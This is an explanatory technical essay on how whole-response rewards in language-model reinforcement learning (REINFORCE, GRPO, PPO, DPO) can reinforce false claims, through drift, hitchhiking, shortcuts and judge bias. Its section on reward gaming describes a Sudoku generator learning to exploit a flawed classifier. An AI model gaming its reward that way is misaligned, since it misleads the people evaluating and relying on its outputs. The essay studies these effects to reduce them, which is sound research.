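# Sequence-level rewards and how false claims are reinforced within rewarded responses

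## What does it mean to give a whole response one reward?

A whole-response reward, or sequence-level reward, is a single score for a language model's complete answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This training helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants, and later into models that reason at length about mathematics and code. An answer may contain dozens of separate statements, some of which may be false. When the algorithm makes a well-scored answer more likely, it also makes any false statements in it more likely, at least in that update.

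### From tokens to a score

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule of this kind, and they call one response sampled from it during training a *rollout*. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response,

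$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Raising the left-hand side means raising terms on the right, and nothing in the formula indicates which terms deserve it.

In pretraining, and in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, every position has a target token and gets its own correction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead operates on the whole response. The online RLHF Book explains that RLHF shows the model what a better answer looks like without giving it a specific answer to copy.

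The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors took part. Some of their work went into demonstrations, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. They also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model: a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which a contractor preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, training minimises

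$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores then stands for the log odds that a person prefers the first response. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance.

A contractor who preferred one biography to another did not mark which sentence led to that choice, so the reward model has to infer it from thousands of other comparisons. The contractors' instructions mentioned truthfulness, but for the training data OpenAI prioritized helpfulness where the two conflicted. The resulting score is also rough. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in the training data with 69.6% accuracy.

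In the last stage, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model gives the whole response one number, and the episode ends. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to get higher numbers.

Since 2024, verifiers have become a common second source of scores. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks the work, and it can replace the reward model for a mathematics problem with a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a form in which the response receives 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, a whole-response reward that depends only on the final answer. It is far less noisy than a reward model for judging whether that answer is correct, but it does not assess any other sentence in the response.

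### One number times every token

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for turning a score into a change in the model. It samples a response, obtains the reward $R$, subtracts a baseline $b$, and changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\big(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T\big), \qquad \text{where } g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term in the sum is a gradient, the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the probability of one token in its context. The factor in front is the *advantage*, which is how much better the response did than expected. The expected score is called the baseline, and it can be, for instance, the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it from the reward makes individual updates less erratic, and leaves their average direction unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on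 the tokens in question. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) gives a more general form of the sum, with a separate advantage for each token. REINFORCE with a whole-response baseline is the special case in which all those advantages are equal.

Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the response makes ten statements. Nine are true, including that she was born in Warsaw and that she discovered polonium and radium with Pierre Curie. The tenth says she died in 1936, but she died in 1934. The reward model scores the response 0.8 because the prose is clear, while responses to this prompt average 0.5. The advantage is +0.3, and it multiplies the gradients of "Warsaw", "polonium" and "1936" alike.

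Suppose that after "she died in" the model gave the correct year, 1934, a probability of 60%, the wrong year that it sampled, 1936, a probability of 25%, and some third year the remaining 15%. Treat each year as one token. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability is one minus that token's probability with respect to its own logit, and minus the other token's probability with respect to each other logit. With an advantage of 0.3 and a step size of one, the logit for 1936 goes up by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the logit for 1934 goes down by 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. If nothing else changes, the probability of the wrong year rises from 25% to about 33%, and that of the correct year falls from 60% to about 52%.

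Every token gets the same multiplier, but tokens that were already likely move less. A token with a probability of 97% gets a push of only 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 on its logit. The update moves the model most where it was uncertain, such as on a date it had only partly learned. Real updates also pass through shared parameters, so a change at one token affects others in ways this calculation leaves out.

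If the same biography had scored 0.3, the advantage would have been −0.2, and the update would have made all nine true statements less likely along with the false one. The calculation is the same whether or not the reward model noticed the error, since it may have lowered the score for the wrong date and still returned 0.8. An *incidental false claim* is a narrower case, a false statement in a response whose reward did not depend on that statement. The wrong date is one if the biography would have scored 0.8 with either year. Other rollouts for the same prompt will contain 1934 and push the other way, so a single update does not determine the average effect.

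### How equal the credit is in each method

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek went on to use for its reasoning model R1, keeps the equality and changes only the baseline. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them all, and gives token $t$ of response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

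The index $t$ appears on the left and nowhere on the right, so every token in a response has the same advantage by construction.

When the outcome reward is 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. If half of the responses are correct, each correct one gets +1. If only one is correct, it gets about +7.9, and so does every token in it, including any mistakes and false claims made on the way to the answer. If all 64 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no reward signal. A rare success on a hard problem therefore gets the strongest push per token, even though it may well be partly due to luck.

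The rest of the GRPO objective does vary by token, but none of it depends on whether a token belongs to a true statement. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value under the policy that produced the samples. This rule matters when developers reuse a batch of samples, but DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so it had no effect there. A separate penalty, computed token by token, discourages drift from a reference model. The original formula also divides each response's sum by the response's length, which gives a token in a short response more weight than one in a long response but treats tokens within a response alike.

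Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, departs from equal credit by design. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual arrangement: the reward for the response lands on its last token, while every token incurs its own penalty in proportion to how much likelier it has become than under the starting model. A second network, the value model, then predicts the final reward from each partial response. In the simplest version the advantage of a token is its own immediate reward plus the change in that prediction,

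$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text before token $t$.

In the biography example, leaving the drift penalty aside, if the year has no effect on the score, a perfect value model predicts the same reward just before and just after "1936", so the false date has an advantage of zero. If the reward model lowers the score for wrong dates, the predicted reward falls after "1936" and the date gets a negative advantage, even in a response that did well overall. In theory, then, PPO avoids reinforcing incidental false claims, though it doesn't punish them either. The drift penalty can't replace a check on truth, because it can only keep the date's probability close to its probability under the starting model.

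All of this depends on the value model, and Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurate such models are. They trained two language models, of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. To obtain a reference value for a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and counted the successes. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the harder problem set, few of the PPO value model's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference at first, but about 65% were later in training. They also gave the value model five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it ranked the best one first. For most of training it did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is more varied. The same value models did well on a standard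 measure of fit, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in outcomes. Assigning credit requires identifying the step that made the difference, and a value model can evidently fail at this even when it predicts well which solutions will succeed.

*VinePPO* replaces the value model with the average reward of several continuations, nine by default, that the policy generates from each intermediate step. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that this beat PPO, GRPO and the other baselines in accuracy on both problem sets. It reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one. They also found that most steps in a solution hardly change the chance of success, though under equal credit those steps still receive the full advantage of the response.

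These results come from school and competition mathematics with fairly small models, so they don't measure how PPO performs on biographies. But they give reason to doubt that having a value model is enough to protect PPO against misplaced credit. Even the better method credits a step according to how much it changes the chance of reaching the right final answer. A false step that leaves that chance unchanged gets an advantage near zero, so the reward does not discourage it.

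Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has neither a separate reward model nor a value model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the policy straight from pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. For each pair, the update follows

$$w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

with a weight $w$ that is large when the policy currently orders the pair wrongly. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and hence over its sentences, so one weight multiplies every sentence of the preferred response and, with the opposite sign, every sentence of the other. If a lively biography with the year 1936 beats a dull one with the year 1934, the update favours the wrong year in the first and works against the right year in the second. Changing this takes a change to the sum itself, as in Mask-DPO, a later variant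 that leaves sentences out according to whether they are true.

DPO's formula limits this effect in two ways. First, when both responses open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so only the text from the first difference onwards affects training. If two responses differed only in a date, the training signal would come entirely from the date and the text after it. Second, DPO makes the preferred response more likely only relative to the dispreferred one. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that when developers first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses, as many do, DPO should lower the probability of those responses on average, even as the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses widens.

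The same paper gives the best reason to think a model can learn to tell good tokens from bad even when all tokens in a pair get equal weight. It computes a score for each token from a trained DPO model by comparing the token's probability before and after training. In its example, a Reddit user has been offered a salary of 38,000 for an entry-level job, and the researchers altered a summary of the post to claim an offer of 250,000 and a management position. The token scores singled out the two false phrases and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. Many comparisons together had apparently taught the model distinctions that no single pair could. This is a qualitative illustration with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, and a salary more than six times too high is easier to detect than a date of death that is two years too late.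 It shows that token-level credit can emerge from whole-response feedback, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### The credit assignment problem

Deciding which parts of a response deserve the reward or the blame is a case of *credit assignment*, a problem Marvin Minsky named in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He observed that a game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind the result, and a learning machine has to divide the credit among them. He thought that dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, would work only where the decisions are largely independent.

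Minsky gives a cautionary example that is close to the modern case. A program by R. M. Friedberg tried to learn to write computer programs 64 instructions long. Whenever a program worked, the system separately reinforced each instruction at its location in memory. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than random guessing would have. Minsky blamed this partly on giving credit to single instructions, which is mostly misplaced because a program works through a group of instructions acting together.

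Whole-response rewards do not fail for language models as they did for Friedberg's system. One likely reason is that his system began with random instructions, whereas a pretrained model already produces many good answers, so training only has to shift the balance among them. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, says that giving every token the same advantage, as GRPO and REINFORCE do, is a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. Responses have been getting longer. Zhang puts a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's average on a hard competition at about 23,000. Agents that browse, run code and call tools routinely pass 100,000. A single outcome reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is.

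Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticized giving a whole response one reward in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a math problem and gets the right answer in three. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including the wrong steps the model took before it found the answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt yields only a single number at the end, which the algorithm applies to the whole attempt. He argued that a person who had solved the problem would review the work and sort out which parts had helped and which had not.

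Karpathy's description is accurate for one update under REINFORCE or GRPO. It fits PPO less well in theory, though the value-model tests suggest that the difference in practice may be small. He also calls the effect noise, which is a milder criticism than the rest of his language implies, because noise, unlike a consistent push, can cancel out over enough rollouts.

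## Is a false claim that earns nothing still reinforced?

Karpathy's word implies that the push on an incidental false claim is only noise, which should cancel out over many rollouts. Under plain REINFORCE it does, because a claim with no effect on the reward gets an average push of zero on its own tokens, even though every well-scored response that contains it makes it more likely. The claim can still become more common by chance, because it tends to follow something that raises the reward, or because it depends on the same parameters as something that does. Some false claims do affect the reward, either because they make a good result more likely or because the judge gives higher scores to responses that contain them.

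### The average push on a token

Take one context $h$, meaning the prompt and the text so far, such as a biography of Marie Curie up to "she died in". Suppose the model samples token $c$ there and the finished response has advantage $A$. The update then changes the logit of each token $a$ in the vocabulary by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a = c] - \pi(a \mid h)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{1}[a=c]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. This is the rule behind the earlier calculation for 1936 and 1934. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives it and points out that the changes across the vocabulary sum to zero. An update can only raise one token relative to others.

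To get the average, write $V(h)$ for the expected reward given the text so far, and $Q(h,a)$ for the expected reward once $a$ has followed. Token $a$ comes up with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, and its logit then gets the full advantage. Whatever token comes up, the logit of $a$ also loses $\pi(a \mid h)$ times the advantage. With a baseline $b$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \eta\,\pi(a \mid h)\Big[\big(Q(h,a) - b\big) - \sum_c \pi(c \mid h)\big(Q(h,c) - b\big)\Big].$$

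The sum is just $V(h) - b$, so the baseline drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \eta\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\big(Q(h,a) - V(h)\big).$$

On average, then, a token's logit changes by its probability times the difference the token makes to the expected reward. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) gives the same expression for a policy with a separate parameter for each action.

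In the Curie example, where the advantage was +0.3, suppose the year doesn't affect the score. The expected reward is then the same after 1936 as before it, and the average push is zero. The model samples 1936 a quarter of the time, and each time its logit gains 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. The other three quarters of the time it samples a different year, and the logit for 1936 loses 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. These changes cancel on average, because a quarter of 0.225 equals three quarters of 0.075. A less likely token gets a bigger push when sampled, which exactly offsets being sampled less often.

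Karpathy's complaint is therefore wrong about the average effect on steps that don't matter to the result. The response's high score would reinforce whichever year the model wrote, and since the probabilities of the possible years must sum to one, none of them gains on average.

### A claim that is there by chance

A small model shows how large the noise is. Suppose a response consists of two choices, which for now are independent. The first is whether to include useful content, U, which happens with probability 0.5. The second is whether to include a false claim, F, which happens with probability 0.3, or something harmless in its place. The reward is 1 if U is present and 0 if not, and does not depend on F. The baseline is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 with U and −0.5 without it.

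| Response contains | How often | Advantage | Push on F's logit (times the learning rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and F | 15% | +0.5 | +0.35 |
| U only | 35% | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| F only | 15% | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 35% | −0.5 | +0.15 |

The last column, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.23. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of samples, so after 100 samples it is about 2.3 times the learning rate, if the policy stays fixed. At a learning rate of 0.1, a total one standard deviation above zero would raise F from 30% to about 40%, and one standard deviation below would lower it to about 21%, because the logit of the harmless alternative moves equally far in the opposite direction. Those two figures average slightly more than 30%, since the mean change is exactly zero for the logit but only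 approximately zero for the probability. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

How much of this noise cancels depends on how often a context recurs. The year of Marie Curie's death may come up in only one prompt, with a group of 16 or 64 rollouts. Training could therefore make the model slightly more or less likely to state many individual facts correctly, without any overall tendency towards falsehood. The standard deviation of a single push is $|A|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a token of probability $p$, so it too is largest for half-learned facts.

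Population geneticists call this kind of movement genetic drift. In a finite population, variants of a gene that make no difference to survival or reproduction still become more or less common, because chance affects which individuals leave offspring. The strength of genetic drift depends on the size of the population, while in training the strength of drift depends on the learning rate, the size of the advantages and the number of rollouts in each update. Genetic drift also continues when all variants are equally fit, whereas the noise in F comes entirely from the reward for U.

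### A claim that follows what earns the reward

Now suppose U comes first, and F follows with probability 0.4 when U is present and 0.2 when it is absent. F still occurs in 30% of responses overall. For example, a model might have learned to write detailed biographies, which people prefer, and get a date wrong more often when it goes into detail.

The reward is settled before the model reaches F, so F doesn't affect it. After U, the advantage is +0.5. F gains 0.30 when it appears, which happens 40% of the time, and loses 0.20 when it doesn't, so the average change is zero. The average change is also zero in responses without U. On average, training leaves the probability of F at 0.4 after U and 0.2 without U.

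However, training does raise the probability of U. When it has gone from 0.5 to 0.95, the overall frequency of F is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.39, up from 0.30. The false claim has become 30% more common even though it earned nothing and the direct updates to each of its tokens averaged zero. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't act directly on F either, because F is exactly as likely after U as it was at the start.

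This is *hitchhiking*, in which a feature becomes more common because it accompanies what the reward favours. The term comes from genetics. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, analysed how the spread of a useful mutation through a population affects neighbouring genes. The mutation first appears on a single chromosome, alongside particular variants, or alleles, of nearby genes. As copies of that stretch of chromosome multiply, so do those alleles, whether or not they do anything for their carriers. The philosopher Elliott Sober would say that there is selection of such an allele but not selection for it. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, notes that Kojima and Schaffer had already used the word in 1967, for two linked mutations that were both under selection.

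What limits hitchhiking in a genome is recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes. It moves the useful mutation onto chromosomes that carry other alleles. Let $s$ be the mutation's advantage, $c$ the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes, and $p_0$ the mutation's starting frequency. In the simplest version of the model, with one copy of each gene per individual, an allele that was absent from the original chromosome ends up at roughly

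$$\frac{c}{s}\,\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

of its former frequency, provided that this fraction is small. For an advantage of 1%, a starting frequency of one in a million and a $c$ of one in 10,000, Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact calculation gives 13%. The carried allele takes up the rest. They also estimated how fast the two processes remove neutral variation. In a population of a million, half of it would disappear through drift in about a million generations. Through hitchhiking it would take between about 5,000 and 491,000, depending on how strong and how frequent selection is.

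Barton (2000) makes the general point in *Genetic hitchhiking* that selection on some genes inevitably disturbs others, even ones with no direct effect on fitness. His review also covers disturbances from inherited fitness differences at loosely linked genes. These are arguably a closer analogy than pure drift for a false claim that is present by chance, since in both cases the randomness comes from selection on something else.

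The comparison has limits. Recombination loosens the tie between neighbouring genes in every generation. In a language model, the tie is a learned conditional probability, which the reward doesn't weaken on average. But that probability limits the effect, so F can never rise above 0.40 in this way, while an allele that never separates from a useful mutation can spread to the whole population. Order also matters in text, because earlier words change the chances of later ones, whereas a neutral allele becomes more common to the same degree whichever side of the useful gene it sits on.

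### A claim that helps to bring the reward about

If the order is reversed so that F comes first, U follows with probability 0.667 after F and 0.429 otherwise. U and F then occur together in 20% of responses, U alone in 30%, F alone in 10% and neither in 40%, the same frequencies as in the previous example. In both examples, responses with F succeed two thirds of the time and those without it 43% of the time. Someone who knew what every response contained and how it scored, but not the order, could not tell the two examples apart.

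They differ in training. The expected reward is 0.5 before F and 0.667 after it, so F's logit gains 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.05 per sample, times the learning rate. F itself is still not checked, but it now makes a rewarded result more likely, so by the definition used here it is no longer an incidental false claim. For example, a solver that wrongly assumes a triangle is right-angled might reach the correct answer more often than one that attempts the general case and makes mistakes.

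The gain need not last, because training also makes U more likely after each of the two openings, and F's advantage depends on U being more likely after the opening with F. If the model learns separately in the two contexts and the steps are small, F's probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.36 and stops when U is equally likely with and without F. The opening without F is more common, so it gets more practice, and F's probability then slowly falls. A false claim that serves as a shortcut can therefore lose its advantage once the model has learned to do without it, although a model that settles early on the shortcut may get little practice at anything else.

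### A claim that the judge pays for

The reward may also respond to F itself. Suppose the choices are independent again, but the judge adds 0.2 to the score whenever F is present, perhaps because the claim sounds authoritative. The expected reward of a response with F is then 0.14 above the average, since the average already includes 30% of the bonus. F's logit gains 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042 per sample. That is slightly less than in the shortcut example, but this push continues after U has become certain, until nearly every response contains F.

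Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, produced an extreme case by having a small model complete Sudoku grids as text. They trained a classifier to recognise valid grids from a million examples, including 500 invalid grids (0.05%) that they deliberately labelled as valid. Only these 500 grids ended in the digit 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but it accepted all 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 7. When they used it as the reward, about 85% of the generator's completions eventually ended in 7, and the share of valid completions stayed below 15% throughout training. A generator trained only to imitate the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

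A final 7 is not a false statement, and these were tiny models. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a pattern that the reward favours even when the pattern makes up only a small share of the judge's training data. This problem is also different from bad credit assignment. The 7 did raise the reward, so more accurate credit assignment would have led the generator to it sooner.

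### A claim that shares parameters with what earns the reward

The formula for the average push treats each logit as if the algorithm could adjust it separately. A real model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update in one context also changes the logits in others. In the simplest case, the logit of token $a$ in context $h$ is the dot product $\phi(h) \cdot w_a$, where $\phi(h)$ is a list of numbers that represents the context and $w_a$ is a list of weights for the token. An update that raises the logit of $a$ in context $h$ then also moves it in another context $h'$ by an amount proportional to $\phi(h) \cdot \phi(h')$, so more of the change carries over when the model represents the two contexts more similarly.

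Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in game-playing agents in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An agent in a corridor learns that the action "descend" achieves nothing there. Because the agent represents the corridor and the staircase at its end similarly, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, where it is the only useful action, even though the agent has not yet reached the staircase. The researchers proved that, under stated conditions, the probability of such an action falls exponentially with the accumulated carry-over from states like the corridor. In their deep networks, the correlation between the representations was between 0.4 and 0.8, and experiments in the games Craftax and MiniHack showed the predicted decline.

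In the two-choice model, U's own logit gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per sample on average. If each unit of that gain carried over to F's logit at a rate of 0.2, F would gain 0.05 per sample, as much as in the shortcut example, even though the average push from its own tokens remained zero. The rate of 0.2 is arbitrary and could just as well be negative, but it might be positive for false claims. If biographies with exact dates outscore vague ones, the update may make the model more likely to give exact dates in general, including for people whose dates it doesn't know. The work on games shows that carry-over can be strong enough to matter, but it does not measure how much of it reaches false claims in a language model, or in which direction.

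### How practical algorithms break the zero average

The zero average relies on three features of plain REINFORCE: the rollouts come from the current policy, the algorithm uses each rollout once, and the push is proportional to the reward. Practical algorithms depart from all three.

Reusing data is the simplest departure. In any batch of 100 rollouts, F will by chance appear a little more often in good responses or in bad ones. Fresh rollouts dilute this chance association, whereas ten passes over the same 100 rollouts repeat it ten times. If the policy changed little between passes, the total push on F would have a spread of about 23 times the learning rate, compared with about 7 times for 1,000 fresh rollouts. Methods that train on a fixed set of preference pairs, as DPO usually does, can have the same problem, because an accidental association in the data remains throughout training.

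Older data cause a second error, because the gains and losses cancel only if F appears in the data as often as the current policy would produce it. Suppose F made up 40% of the continuations after U when the model generated the batch, but updates have since reduced it to 30%. With an advantage of +0.5, the uncorrected average push on F is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = +0.05, back towards its old frequency. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current to its old probability, but clipping partly undoes the correction.

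Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, still gives F zero reinforcement on average when F has no influence on the reward. The average reinforcement can be nonzero when F changes the distribution of rewards but not their mean. Suppose responses without F always score 0.5, while those with F score 0.6 four times out of five, because the claim impresses the judge, and 0.1 the fifth time, because the judge catches it. Both kinds of response average 0.5, so plain REINFORCE gives F no reinforcement on average. In a GRPO group of two, however, normalisation turns any unequal pair of scores into +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the difference. When only one of the two responses contains F, that response scores higher four times out of five, so training makes F more likely. The effect is smaller in larger groups because their standard deviation varies less from one group to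 the next.

GRPO's division by response length also affects whether F is reinforced. If F adds 20 tokens to a response of 100, every token in the longer response gets 17% less weight. After a good start, where the advantage is positive, this favours leaving F out, because each token in the longer response is reinforced less. After a bad start it favours including F, because each token is penalised less.

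Clipping has attracted the most attention because of an experiment with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding a selected set of wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards did little for most other models, such as those in the Llama and OLMo families, and made some of them worse.

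Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions, although it could not run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, and it was right about 61% of the time with code and at most 35% of the time without. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Code corresponds to F here, except that it happened to be helpful. The reward could not have favoured code, because it was random.

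Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With random rewards, the expected advantage is zero for every response, so the expected update would also be zero without clipping, but clipping makes it nonzero. In their runs, the clipping limit was a change of 20% of a token's old probability. A token at 0.85 would have a ceiling of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase, but a token at 0.02 hits its ceiling at 0.024. Over many updates, they argue, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. They tested the idea by removing clipping in several ways, including making only one update per batch, so that the policy never moved away from the one that had produced the samples. Code use and accuracy then no longer rose reliably. Separate runs went up or down depending on the random seed, as they would under drift.

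Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model and random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They argue that clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied, which may help or hurt. On harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under random rewards resembled a random walk.

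The comparison of sizes is less decisive than it looks, because the unclipped part averages zero and so grows only with the square root of the number of rollouts, while a bias that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number. At a ratio of 17 to 1, the bias would catch up after about 300 rollouts, a small fraction of a training run. The conflicting experiments are harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less credit when most responses are correct. But in their model, correct responses still receive exactly zero credit on average, so the proposal can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

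*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also tested random and inverted rewards. According to Chen and colleagues, it attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that Qwen's models had seen the test problems in pretraining and training brought out memorised solutions. Chen and colleagues reply that a Llama model trained on another model's outputs also gained, while a smaller Qwen model, which may also have been contaminated, did not gain as much. But they also report signs of contamination in the Llama model's base and teacher, so its gains don't rule out the explanation. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

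None of these explanations involves a check on truth. If clipping favours what is already likely, it should strengthen a common misconception that the model repeats 85% of the time and hold back an invented claim that it produces 2% of the time. It would do the same to true statements with those probabilities. The bias also requires several updates per batch, so it depends on the training settings and is not inherent to whole-response rewards.

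### Finer credit and new information

Giving each token the credit it deserves would not remedy this, because it would make the updates less noisy without changing their average. Suppose an algorithm used the exact value of $Q(h,a) - V(h)$ for every token in place of the response's advantage. This value is the average of the response's advantage given the context $h$ and the sampled token $a$. The rest of the update rule depends only on $h$ and $a$, so the substitution leaves the average update the same.

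| Relation of F to the reward | Average push from F's own tokens | Spread with a whole-response reward | Spread with perfect credit | Course of F with perfect credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of U | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | Stays at 0.30 |
| Follows U | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | Rises to 0.39 |
| Makes U more likely | +0.05 | 0.22 | 0.04 | Rises to about 0.36, then slowly falls |
| Earns 0.2 from the judge | +0.042 | 0.23 | 0.04 | Rises towards 1 |
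| Shares parameters with U | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | Gains 0.05 per sample through U |

Perfect credit assignment solves the problem in the top row, which was due entirely to chance. It does not change hitchhiking, and it makes the model more reliably learn false claims that help earn the reward. Real credit assignment methods are imperfect, and their errors can also shift the average.

Zhang makes a related point by defining the credit of a token, step or tool call as the expected difference in reward between what the model did and a stated alternative, with the verifier and the way the response continues both held fixed. Changing the verifier changes what credit measures. For an ordinary text response, one can estimate credit by generating many continuations from the same point. For agents, this can be impossible because their environment may contain facts that the text doesn't record. Zhang constructs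 two imaginary worlds that produce identical records of text, actions and rewards, even though the action raises the expected reward by half a point in one world and lowers it by half a point in the other.

Training reliably makes F less likely only if the reward is lower when F is present. Sometimes the existing reward is already lower in that case. If U followed only a third of the time after F and 57% of the time otherwise, F would lose 0.05 per sample without anyone checking it, because the error spoils the result. Errors in a calculation can have this effect. A wrong date near the end of a biography usually can't, so the reward needs added information about whether the claim is true.

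A single score for the whole response can provide that information. In the example in which F follows U, suppose a fact-checker deducts 0.2 from the response's score whenever F is present. Each response with U then lowers F's logit after U by an average of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048. If the baseline stays at 0.5, a single response that contains F still raises the logit by 0.18, because the response scores above the baseline even after the deduction. The accumulated decrease reaches twice the size of the noise after about 60 responses with U. With perfect credit for the same reward, every one of those responses would lower the logit, by 0.072 when it contains F and by 0.032 when it doesn't.

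## Does it matter more what the reward checks than how finely it is spread?

The fact-checker in the last example makes the false claim less likely even though its deduction applies to the whole response. Training runs on real models show the same effect. When each response gets one score and every token gets equal credit, changing what the score measures can cut the rate of unsupported claims by more than a third. It can also raise that rate, or make errors harder for people to notice, if the score depends on how good an answer looks to a judge that can't check it.

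### One model, three rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, an October 2025 paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares three rewards for whole responses. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They selected prompts that called for checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and stored up to ten web pages of evidence for each prompt.

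One reward was a language model's rating of general quality. Another was the share of a response's factual claims that the evidence supports, which the researchers computed with VeriScore, a tool that extracts the claims and checks each one. The researchers proposed a binary reward, for which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole response with eight retrieved passages and returned 0 if it found a contradiction and 1 if it didn't. Claims the passages didn't mention did not count against the response.

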